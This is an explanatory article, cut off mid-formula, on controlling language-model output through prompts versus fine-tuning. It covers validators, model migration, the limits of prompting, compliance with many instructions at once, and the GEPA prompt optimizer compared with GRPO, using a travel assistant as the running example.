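# Controlling Language-Model Output Quality by Prompt or by Fine-Tuning, and How Prompts Hold Up When the Model Changes

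## What do prompt adjustment and fine-tuning each change?

Prompt adjustment and fine-tuning are the two main ways to control what a large language model writes. A language model generates text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment is and picking one. Developers who build products on these models usually want something narrower than what the models produce by default. Prompt adjustment changes the instructions sent with every request, while fine-tuning trains the model further to change its defaults.

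A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Write θ for the weights, s for the developer's instructions, x for the user's request and y for the output. The model then assigns a probability to every possible output:

p_θ(y | s, x) = ∏ₜ p_θ(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token, or fragment of text, at position t, and it depends on the instructions, the request and everything the model has written so far. Prompt adjustment changes s to find a better version and leaves θ alone, while fine-tuning replaces θ with θ′. Both methods change how likely the model is to produce a given output. Since the output is normally drawn at random, the same prompt to the same model can give a good answer one time and a poor one the next.

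In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) uses terms from control theory to argue that prompting searches among the behaviours a fixed model can reach, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours are reachable. This distinction holds if "reachable" means likely enough to be useful, since a model gives almost any string of words some minute probability. However, nobody can list a model's reachable behaviours in advance, so a team that fails to find a working prompt doesn't know whether none exists or whether it stopped looking too early.

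### Quality standards, and a travel assistant

Prompt adjustment and fine-tuning make little sense without a definition of good output. A quality standard is a list of requirements, each a property that an output either has or lacks. Each requirement needs a validator to check whether an output meets it. The validator can be a short program, a person, or a second language model (a "judge model").

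Suppose a developer builds a travel assistant on a rented model. The assistant must keep its answers short (for example, under 200 words), never book anything, and warn travellers about visas on international trips. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists twenty requirements for an assistant of this kind, including the rules on booking and visas. The length limit is not on that list, but it makes the example more realistic because every warning uses up words.

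The three rules need different validators. For the length rule, a script can count words. For the booking rule, a script can search the logs for calls to a booking tool, if the assistant has one. If the assistant only writes text, a judge model has to check for sentences like "I've reserved your room." For the visa rule, the validator has to determine whether the trip crosses a border, then check for the warning. The first step can be difficult because the request may not mention where the traveller lives. A weekend in Geneva is a foreign trip for someone from Lyon but not for someone from Zurich.

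Yang and colleagues wrote validators for 60 requirements across three tasks, some as Python scripts and some as judge models. On a sample they checked by hand, the judge models agreed with people 95.6% of the time on average. That is good, but it still leaves about one verdict in 23 in dispute, so a two-point gap between two prompts may come from the judge rather than the prompts. They also instructed the judge models to return a pass whenever a requirement did not apply. If 60% of requests are for domestic trips, an assistant that never mentions visas would therefore score 60% on a requirement to mention them for international trips. A satisfaction rate for a conditional requirement means little unless the reader knows whether it counts cases where the requirement does not apply.

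There is also no correct list of requirements for a task. Yang and colleagues had three annotators pick the important requirements and kept any that at least one of them chose, reasoning that different developers have different priorities.

In symbols, let vᵢ(x, y) equal 1 when output y meets requirement i for request x, and 0 when it doesn't. The satisfaction rate is

qᵢ(s, θ) = E[vᵢ(x, y)]

averaged over the requests that users send and the outputs that the model draws in reply. Prompt adjustment tries to raise these rates by changing s. Fine-tuning tries to raise them by changing θ.

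### Control through the prompt

The simplest way to control a model through its prompt is to give it an instruction. Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI calls this a developer message, and according to its *Prompt engineering*, it takes priority over whatever the user types. A traveller who writes "just book it for me" should therefore not be able to switch off the booking rule.

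The developer can also add a handful of sample requests with the desired answers to the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Engineers call this few-shot prompting. It looks a bit like training, but it doesn't change the weights. The examples are more text in s, and the model has to process them again with every request.

A developer can also automate the rewriting. A prompt optimizer runs a prompt on test examples, scores the outputs with the validators, has a language model revise the prompt based on the failures, and keeps the revision if the score goes up. Dingler used one on a prompt for sorting eight support tickets by severity. With the starting prompt, which specified only the output format, the model sorted six tickets correctly. After fourteen scoring calls, the optimizer had produced a prompt that included a severity scale inferred from the failures, and the model sorted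 seven correctly. A later revision scored six, so the optimizer discarded it.

A one-ticket improvement is no evidence that optimizers work well, but the run does show how they work and one way they can go wrong. The winning prompt still contained the rewriting model's own deliberations and broke off in the middle of a guideline. The loop kept it because its score was higher, and no step checked the text of the prompt.

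A prompt optimizer produces ordinary text. The similar-sounding "prompt tuning" instead uses training to find strings of numbers, unreadable to people, that go in front of the input, and it requires access to the model's internals.

### Control through the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of correct behaviour, each pairing a request with a target answer y*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p_θ(y* | s, x), which makes the target answer more probable. In its guide to tuning Gemini models, Google puts the typical dataset at hundreds to thousands of examples.

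Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Preference tuning suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a pleasant tone. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no target answers. The model generates several candidates for each request, a scoring function grades them, and training makes high-scoring candidates more likely. On Google's service, the developer can combine up to 16 weighted scoring functions, including custom code and judge models, and a few dozen to a few hundred requests are typically enough for training. The travel assistant's three validators could serve as scoring functions with little or no change. A prompt optimizer could also use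 them, so work on a quality standard is useful with either method.

All of these can update every weight in the model, but they often train an adapter instead. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction, so the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. But an adapter is a correction to one set of weights, so it is meaningful only with the base model on which the developer trained it.

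### The visa rule, imposed twice

To impose the visa rule through the prompt, the developer adds a sentence to the system prompt:

> If the trip crosses a national border, remind the traveller to check visa and entry rules for their passport. Do not mention visas for domestic trips.

From then on, the sentence is part of s in every conversation. Anyone on the team can read, edit or delete it, and any change takes effect with the next request.

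To impose the same rule by supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects a few hundred travel requests and writes the answer they want for each, instead of writing the rule out as a sentence. For a traveller from Toronto who asks for five days in Hanoi, the target answer is a short itinerary that ends with a reminder to check Vietnam's entry rules. For another who asks for a weekend in Montreal, it is an itinerary with no reminder. Without domestic examples like the second, training would reward adding a reminder to every itinerary, because the data would fit that rule as well as the intended one.

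After training, the visa reminder is more likely to follow requests for foreign trips, even though s doesn't mention visas. The rule is now only a tendency spread through θ′, so nobody can look it up there, and revising it requires new examples and another training run.

With preference tuning, the developer would instead supply two Hanoi itineraries, identical except for the reminder, and mark the one with the reminder as better. With reinforcement fine-tuning, they would supply only the requests, and the visa validator would score the model's itineraries.

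Examples have an advantage when a rule is hard to put into words. Google gives the case of teaching a model when to be terse and when to be expansive, which a developer may find easier to demonstrate than to describe. The visa rule, by contrast, fits in two sentences, so it is a natural candidate for the prompt. Developers can also combine the two methods, since, as Dingler points out, a fine-tuned model still uses a prompt that needs maintenance.

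A developer can also do neither, usually by accident. Yang and colleagues took their trip-advisor task from a publicly shared prompt that ruled out booking and never mentioned visas. They call a prompt underspecified when it leaves out a requirement that matters, so that the model's default behaviour determines how the requirement is handled. The defaults may be fine, but they depend on θ, which a developer who rents the model doesn't control.

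### How a model changes under a prompt

Providers sell access to models by name. A name can refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. You can't tell which it is from the name alone. Google used gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for the snapshot gemini-2.0-flash-001. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, but the older claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated snapshot.

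A model's retirement is the date after which its provider no longer serves it. Migration means moving an application and its prompts to another model. In the notation above, the prompt s stays the same while θ becomes θ′, and a requirement has regressed if qᵢ(s, θ′) is lower than qᵢ(s, θ). This can happen in three ways.

A silent update changes the model without any change to the developer's code. Aliases are the usual cause. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the alias chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google moved gemini-flash-latest to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. Google's updates are not entirely silent, because it promises two weeks' notice by email, but an application that nobody is watching will still switch to the new model.

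Pinning a snapshot removes most of this risk. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name fixed, but warns that changes to the surrounding software, such as safety filters and the code that samples each token, occasionally alter behaviour slightly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in how they processed images, keeping the same model names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

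Changing models is easier when the developer chooses to upgrade. They see a better or cheaper model, try the travel assistant's prompt on it, compare the satisfaction rates, and switch only if they like the result. The old model remains available, so there is no deadline, and the developer loses only an afternoon if the test goes badly.

When a provider retires a model, developers have a deadline to replace it. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, which is hard to miss. Google sometimes redirects requests to another model instead, which is less disruptive but arguably riskier. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it deprecated the model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers who had specified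 the older version kept getting answers, but from a model they had never tested.

### Who can use which method

Anyone who can send a request to a model can adjust its prompt, but fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a provider willing to train the model for the customer.

With open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, a team can fine-tune the model on its own machines or pay for a service to do it. Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers several sizes of the company's open-weight Gemma 4 models. With closed models, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains and serves the model without releasing the weights. Google offers this for some Gemini models. Amazon Web Services offers it for Amazon's Nova models, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also lists Claude 3 Haiku, a small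 2024 model that Anthropic retired from its own platform in April 2026.

Developers often can't fine-tune the newest closed models. The tunable models listed in OpenAI's *Model optimization* all date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. A developer who wants the travel assistant to run on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, can't fine-tune that model on OpenAI's platform and has to use the prompt to make the assistant give the visa warning.

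## How far can a prompt control what a model writes?

A system prompt can shape a whole answer because its instructions are part of the input for every token. A rule about visas, for example, is as available at the 150th token of an itinerary as at the first. The model's own words also become part of the input and influence what it writes next. Once it has written "Before you fly, check", it is likely to continue with something about entry rules.

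Without instructions, it is often unclear what kind of text should come next. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives the example of "I didn't enjoy the movie". During training, a model may have seen such a sentence followed by the rest of the review, a label like "negative", or a French translation. Adding "Translate into French" makes the translation far more likely than the others.

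Models treat phrases in a prompt as instructions because developers trained them to. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) traces this to two results. Researchers fine-tuned FLAN on more than 60 tasks phrased as instructions, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings, and people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion.

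This training also has to teach the model whose instructions take priority. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no separate input for instructions. As Petrov and colleagues point out, the system prompt, the user's message and the answer so far form one sequence of tokens. The model therefore gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's only as far as training has made it do so.

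Still, a few words in a system prompt can have a large effect. In May 2025, according to Dingler, one unreviewed edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. System prompts can also reduce unwanted habits that a model picked up in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for such habits, then repeated the search with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. The prompts greatly reduced the failure rates but did not eliminate the failures.

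### What a prompt can't do to a fixed model

Petrov and colleagues looked for the limits of prompting inside the attention layers, where a transformer passes information between tokens. For the token at position i, an attention layer gives every position j a weight A_ij. The weights add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum

tᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of numbers that represents token j, and W_V is one of the layer's trained matrices. The layer works out the weights by scoring xᵢ against each xⱼ, using other trained matrices. Now put one extra vector, s₁, in front of the text. It takes some share aᵢ of the attention, and all the other weights shrink by the same factor:

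A′_ij = (1 − aᵢ) A_ij

t′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ + aᵢ W_V s₁

If an attention layer gives "Hanoi" twice as much weight as "Toronto", adding a prefix vector doesn't change that ratio. The vector only shifts the layer's output towards W_V s₁, a direction that doesn't depend on the request. A longer prefix can shift the output in more directions, but the ratio stays the same. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it can change the matrices used to compute the attention scores. The proof concerns prefixes made of trained vectors, which can do everything a text prompt can and more, so the limit applies to text prompts too.

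The proof covers a single layer and assumes the layer's inputs stay the same. A real model has dozens of layers, and a prefix can change the attention in one layer by changing the output of the layer before it. Petrov and colleagues showed that, for a simplified pair of layers, this indirect influence is still narrower than fine-tuning's.

They also tested the idea on small models. A one-layer transformer trained to sort ten digits into ascending order did so with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix scored 0%. Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the skill. A model was trained on a random mix of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which task to perform. A prefix got it to perform the chosen task at least 90% of the time.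 In a larger model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could combine two skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% for counting how often each digit occurred, which required a new skill.

So prompts can select and combine skills the model learned in training, but they can't add a missing one. This limits most writing tasks only mildly, since a current model has seen short itineraries and visa warnings. Researchers dispute whether fixed attention ratios explain why prefixes do badly in large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large models and still performed poorly, so something else may be the cause.

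A coin-flipping example shows how a model's training limits what a prompt can do. Suppose a model has learned from coins of every possible bias, and so estimates a coin's bias from the flips it has seen. A developer wants it to predict a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. No series of flips in the prompt can prepare the model perfectly for this, because more flips always narrow its estimate around a single bias, and the developer needs it to consider two. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that using trained vectors as the prompt improved predictions in such cases but could not remove the limit, and that changing the model's weights gave more flexibility.

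In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) report experiments that make prompts look much more powerful. They use the reachable set, a concept from control theory that also underlies Dingler's distinction between prompting and fine-tuning. In their version, the set contains every output y that the model produces when some prompt of at most k tokens is placed before a text x₀.

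To estimate its size, they took 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce the token that came next in the original. They succeeded more than 97% of the time. In a smaller test, they could elicit the 75 tokens that were already most likely at least 85% of the time. When the target could be any token in the vocabulary, the search succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

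These figures come from conditions that make control easier. The model always picked its most likely token instead of drawing at random, and the target was one token long, whereas an itinerary has hundreds. The search also used the internals of three 2023 models, and a customer renting a closed model can't see its internals. But the search may have missed prompts that work, so the true figures may be higher. Bhargava and colleagues did prove that no prompt of k tokens can produce certain outputs of a single attention layer, though the bound rules out less as k grows.

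The biggest difference from ordinary use is that Bhargava and colleagues could search for a new prompt for every passage, while a developer has to write one system prompt for all requests. Petrov and colleagues show by counting that there are too few prompts to cover every possible task. In a language with three tokens, there are three one-token prompts but 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token request. At least 24 of these assignments are therefore impossible for any given model with a one-token prompt.

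In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for text prompts of bounded length. They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof uses special transformers built from logic puzzles, so it is weak evidence of how hard the search is on real models. Prompt optimizers may still find good prompts, but they should not be expected to guarantee the best one.

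Their results on prompt length are closer to practice, though abstract. With high probability, prompts much shorter than the task don't help much, and prompts much longer than the task make the model give the same answer to every request of the same length with the same last token. Developers often use system prompts far longer than the answers without this happening, so the theorem probably describes extremes. Yu and colleagues also found that a prompt's score carries over to new requests only if there are more test examples than, roughly, tokens in the prompt. By that measure, the eight support tickets in Dingler's optimizer run were far too few.

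### Many requirements at once

Even when a model can meet each requirement, it may not meet all of them in the same output. Suppose a quality standard has 20 requirements, and the model meets each one 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, it meets all 20 in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of outputs. To meet all 20 in 95% of outputs, it would have to meet each requirement about 99.74% of the time.

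Independence is an assumption, and the share of perfect outputs depends heavily on it. That share would be 98% if the failures always fell in the same outputs, but only 60% if no two failures shared an output. Vasileva (2026) measured how failures overlap in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, giving 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints on a short text and checking every constraint with a program. The correlation of failures between pairs of constraints averaged 0.067, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always fail together. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that involves the sentence count.

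Her models met a single constraint about 72% of the time on average, and each added constraint cut that rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, they met each one 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of texts. The simple formula, which multiplies 41% by itself eight times, gives less than 0.1%, far below the actual rate. The gap is probably because the average mixes strong and weak models. GPT-5.5 met 80% of all constraints and Kimi K2.6 met 16%, so the strong models would account for most of the texts that met all eight.

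GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of perfect texts fell below half at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. A travel assistant should do better than this, because many of Vasileva's constraints are word puzzles, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count or avoiding a given letter.

As prompts became more crowded, compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words. Models had the most trouble with rules that they must keep track of throughout the text. In the travel assistant, a crowded prompt probably threatens the length limit more than the visa reminder, which takes one sentence. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found similar differences when GPT-4o had only one instruction to follow. The model included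 required keywords 98% of the time and never broke a ban on commas, but got the sentence count right only 73% of the time and one type of character count 62% of the time. One weak requirement can greatly reduce how often a model meets the full set. If 19 requirements each hold 98% of the time and one holds 62% of the time, only 42% of outputs meet all 20.

Compliance starts higher with more realistic rules but also collapses as the list grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, appeared in every list, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

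| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 must have followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, even though the added rules were mostly the easier kind. Its score with 10 rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have written a perfect essay with 40 rules 77% of the time, but it managed 24%. Some rules may also have made others harder to follow, since every required word uses up part of the word count.

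Keyword tests give the most optimistic results. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords. With all 500, the best of 20 models included 68%. Kutomanov describes three patterns of decline. Reasoning models such as o3 were nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o fell fast from the start. In 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported the improvement in its title after a rerun on newer models. Arize sells monitoring tools for AI applications, but an improvement is plausible, and models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better still. However, including a keyword is close to the easiest thing a prompt can ask for. Crowding hardly affected it in Vasileva's tests,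 so progress on IFScale may not carry over to the length limit.

Real system prompts mix all these types of rule. The instructions that *AGENTIF* (2025) collected from working AI agents averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, some of them conditional like the visa rule. According to Kutomanov, the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting long tasks into smaller ones, each with its own short instructions.

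In Vasileva's tests of other remedies, asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Letting it check and revise its own text raised the number of constraints it could handle by only one or two, as did generating five texts and counting a success if any passed. If the five attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen by more than 50 percentage points at the most favourable number of constraints. It rose by only 22 to 24 points, because a model that fails a set of constraints once tends to fail it again.

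The choice of validator also affects these numbers. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which a judge model passed 66% of answers as completely correct, while a program passed 21%. A long list of rules can also make a model worse at the task. In another study Kutomanov describes, formatting requirements cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

### Contradicting users and long conversations

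In the tests described so far, no user contradicted the instructions. Users of a travel assistant will, for instance by writing "skip the visa stuff", and the model can then follow the user even though the developer's instructions are supposed to take priority.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models using real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a public chatbot site. The models often ignored relevant rules or failed to resolve conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Fine-tuning on realistic examples of such conflicts improved results considerably, as did classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without some of its instructions and exaggerates the difference. Reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which were new at the time, also performed better, but unevenly. Mu and colleagues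 concluded that no technique then available made models follow system prompts reliably. These models are now well over a year old, so the failure rates have probably changed.

When a rule must never fail, the developer can often enforce it outside the prompt. For example, an assistant with no booking tool can't book a flight, whatever the user writes. It could still claim to have booked one, so the prompt needs an instruction against that.

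Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that takes constraints from real conversations and tests whether a model still follows them after 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a constraint halfway through brought accuracy back to its starting level, but accuracy then declined faster. A judge model scored the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

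Part of the trouble seems to be that models fail to find the rules, even when they could follow them. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark that Kutomanov also covers, users added requirements one by one over as many as 20 turns. The share of requirements met fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised it by 22 points on average. A program checked every requirement, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain. The travel assistant's developer could have the application add the three rules again after each new message. This uses some extra tokens, and each repeat adds another chance for two versions of the rules to differ.

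### Wording and format

A prompt's effect also depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity.

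Newer models' results vary much less with the prompt's format, at least when prompts are short. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. With 40 or 80 rules, four of the five models scored within about 2.5 points of their plain-text results when the rules were in prose or a table. With 80 rules, the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 11 points lower with prose than with plain text and 15 points lower with a table. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

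Format mattered more when the prompt contained a very long document. Eliav asked models to find facts in an invented reference work, and they found nearly all of the facts in every format when the work was no longer than about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text and at least 82% in the other formats. But at 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text. No format was best in every case, so a developer with long documents has to test the formats on their own model.

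Putting rules in the system prompt also isn't always better. In a test with 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The users in this test never contradicted the rules, so the test doesn't measure the main advantage of a system prompt.

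The order of the rules seems to matter only in long lists. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found almost no link between a constraint's position and whether the model followed it. Distyl AI's *IFScale* reports a bias towards earlier instructions. According to Kutomanov, this bias was strongest with 150 to 200 instructions.

The effect of rewording a prompt is harder to judge. Kutomanov cites a study that gave models several close variants of each task and counted a task as solved only if the model solved every variant. Even the most robust model, GPT-5, scored 18.3% lower. But a model can fail one of several attempts by chance. If it solved each variant 95% of the time regardless of wording, it would solve all five out of five only 77% of the time, a drop of about 19%. To tell whether a new wording changed the results, a team first has to run the old one several times and measure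 how much its results vary.

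## Which meets a quality standard better, a prompt or fine-tuning?

To compare a prompt with a fine-tuned model fairly, a team has to use the same base model, examples and validators for both, and put similar effort into each. In studies, the effort is often unequal because researchers tend to care about one method and treat the other as a baseline. A team that spends a month on training data and ten minutes on the prompt will probably conclude that fine-tuning is better.

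A well-known early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning used a different base model for each. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a prompting method called Medprompt. It finds solved exam questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then asks the new question several times, shuffling the answer options, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, while Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. Because the base models differ, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the prompt and how much from GPT-4. It may still have been useful to a hospital choosing a model in 2023, since it showed that a stronger general model could replace a medically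 tuned one.

*LoRA Land* (2024), from the fine-tuning company Predibase, reached the opposite conclusion. Its small open models, each with an adapter trained for one task, beat GPT-4 by an average of 10 points across 31 tasks. The base models again differed, and this time GPT-4 received only a simple prompt with at most one example.

One way to equalize effort is to have software write the prompts within a fixed budget. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) did this to compare ways of combining several model calls, giving each method up to 750 scored runs of the same prompt optimizer. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that even comparisons between models can be misleading unless the prompts are optimized first. By the same reasoning, testing a one-line prompt doesn't show how well prompting can work.

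### GEPA against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair test. It compares a prompt optimizer, also called GEPA, with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Both methods learn from rollouts, where a rollout is one scored run of the system on one example.

GEPA starts with a pool of one simple prompt. In each round, it takes a prompt from the pool, runs it on three training examples, and records the inputs, the model's reasoning and the outputs. The validators return a score and, where possible, a written comment. For the travel assistant, the comment might be "no visa warning, although the trip goes from Toronto to Hanoi". A language model then reads the record, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it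 to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA chooses the next prompt to rewrite from those that have the top score on at least one validation example. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example, then picks among the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. A prompt that handles domestic weekends unusually well can therefore stay in the pool even if its average score is mediocre. If the search always rewrites the best prompt so far, it tends to get stuck on variations of a single idea. On four tasks, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

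The rewritten prompts can be much more detailed than the originals. One part of a question-answering system wrote a second search query after reading the results of the first. Its original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version included an instruction to search for whatever the first query had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the second query should be about the region.

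The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, gets less information from each rollout. It draws a group of answers to the same request, 12 in most of these experiments, and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the answer's score, and r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A low score doesn't tell the model that a visa warning was missing. The model can only learn this gradually, as answers with the warning keep scoring higher than answers without it.

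The table gives test scores in percent. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (obeying output constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
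| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and its average lead was about six points. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search Wikipedia more than once. On the other four tasks, the average lead was less than one point. GRPO's six-point win on AIME-2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems. The model attempted each problem five times, so six points is nine answers out of 150.

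IFBench looks most like a quality standard, because it tests constraints such as using a word at least three times. GEPA gained less than two points there, and GRPO finished below the untuned model. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different branches of the search lost almost nine points. However, IFBench deliberately tests kinds of constraint that are missing from the training data, whereas a developer can train on the requirements the product has to meet. PUPA, which scores each answer on its quality and on how much private information it leaks, may be a better guide for the travel assistant. GEPA beat GRPO by five points on PUPA.

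GEPA and GRPO used the same base model, examples and scoring, but it is harder to judge whether they received equal effort. GRPO trained an adapter, and Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings for it by hand. When they let GRPO update all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, the gap stayed about the same. But GEPA also received written comments, such as which documents the system had still not found, while GRPO received only the scores. They also note that recent projects often give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prompt optimizer learns faster from a few thousand trials with informative feedback, but weaker evidence about which method would do better with unlimited trials.

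*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes how efficiently a method searches from which behaviours it can produce at all. A prompt optimizer can search more efficiently than fine-tuning but produce a narrower range of behaviours. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO overall, though GRPO did better on some tasks.

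### Later tests of prompt optimizers

GEPA's large gains don't appear everywhere. In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tried it on two newer open models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning*. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. On HotpotQA it helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the original one-line prompt. Unlike the original GEPA test on HotpotQA, however, this one gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the relevant ones, so it had no search queries to write. Much of GEPA's original gain on HotpotQA probably came from better queries.

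On MATH-500, DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in a format the scoring program could read, and less from better mathematics. A developer with a quality standard would still value this gain, since a correct answer in the wrong format also fails the standard.

Giummarra and colleagues also explain why a prompt that wins in validation can disappoint afterwards. Suppose an optimizer tries k prompts on n examples, and none is really better than the original. The luckiest will still appear better by roughly

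(σ_Δ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

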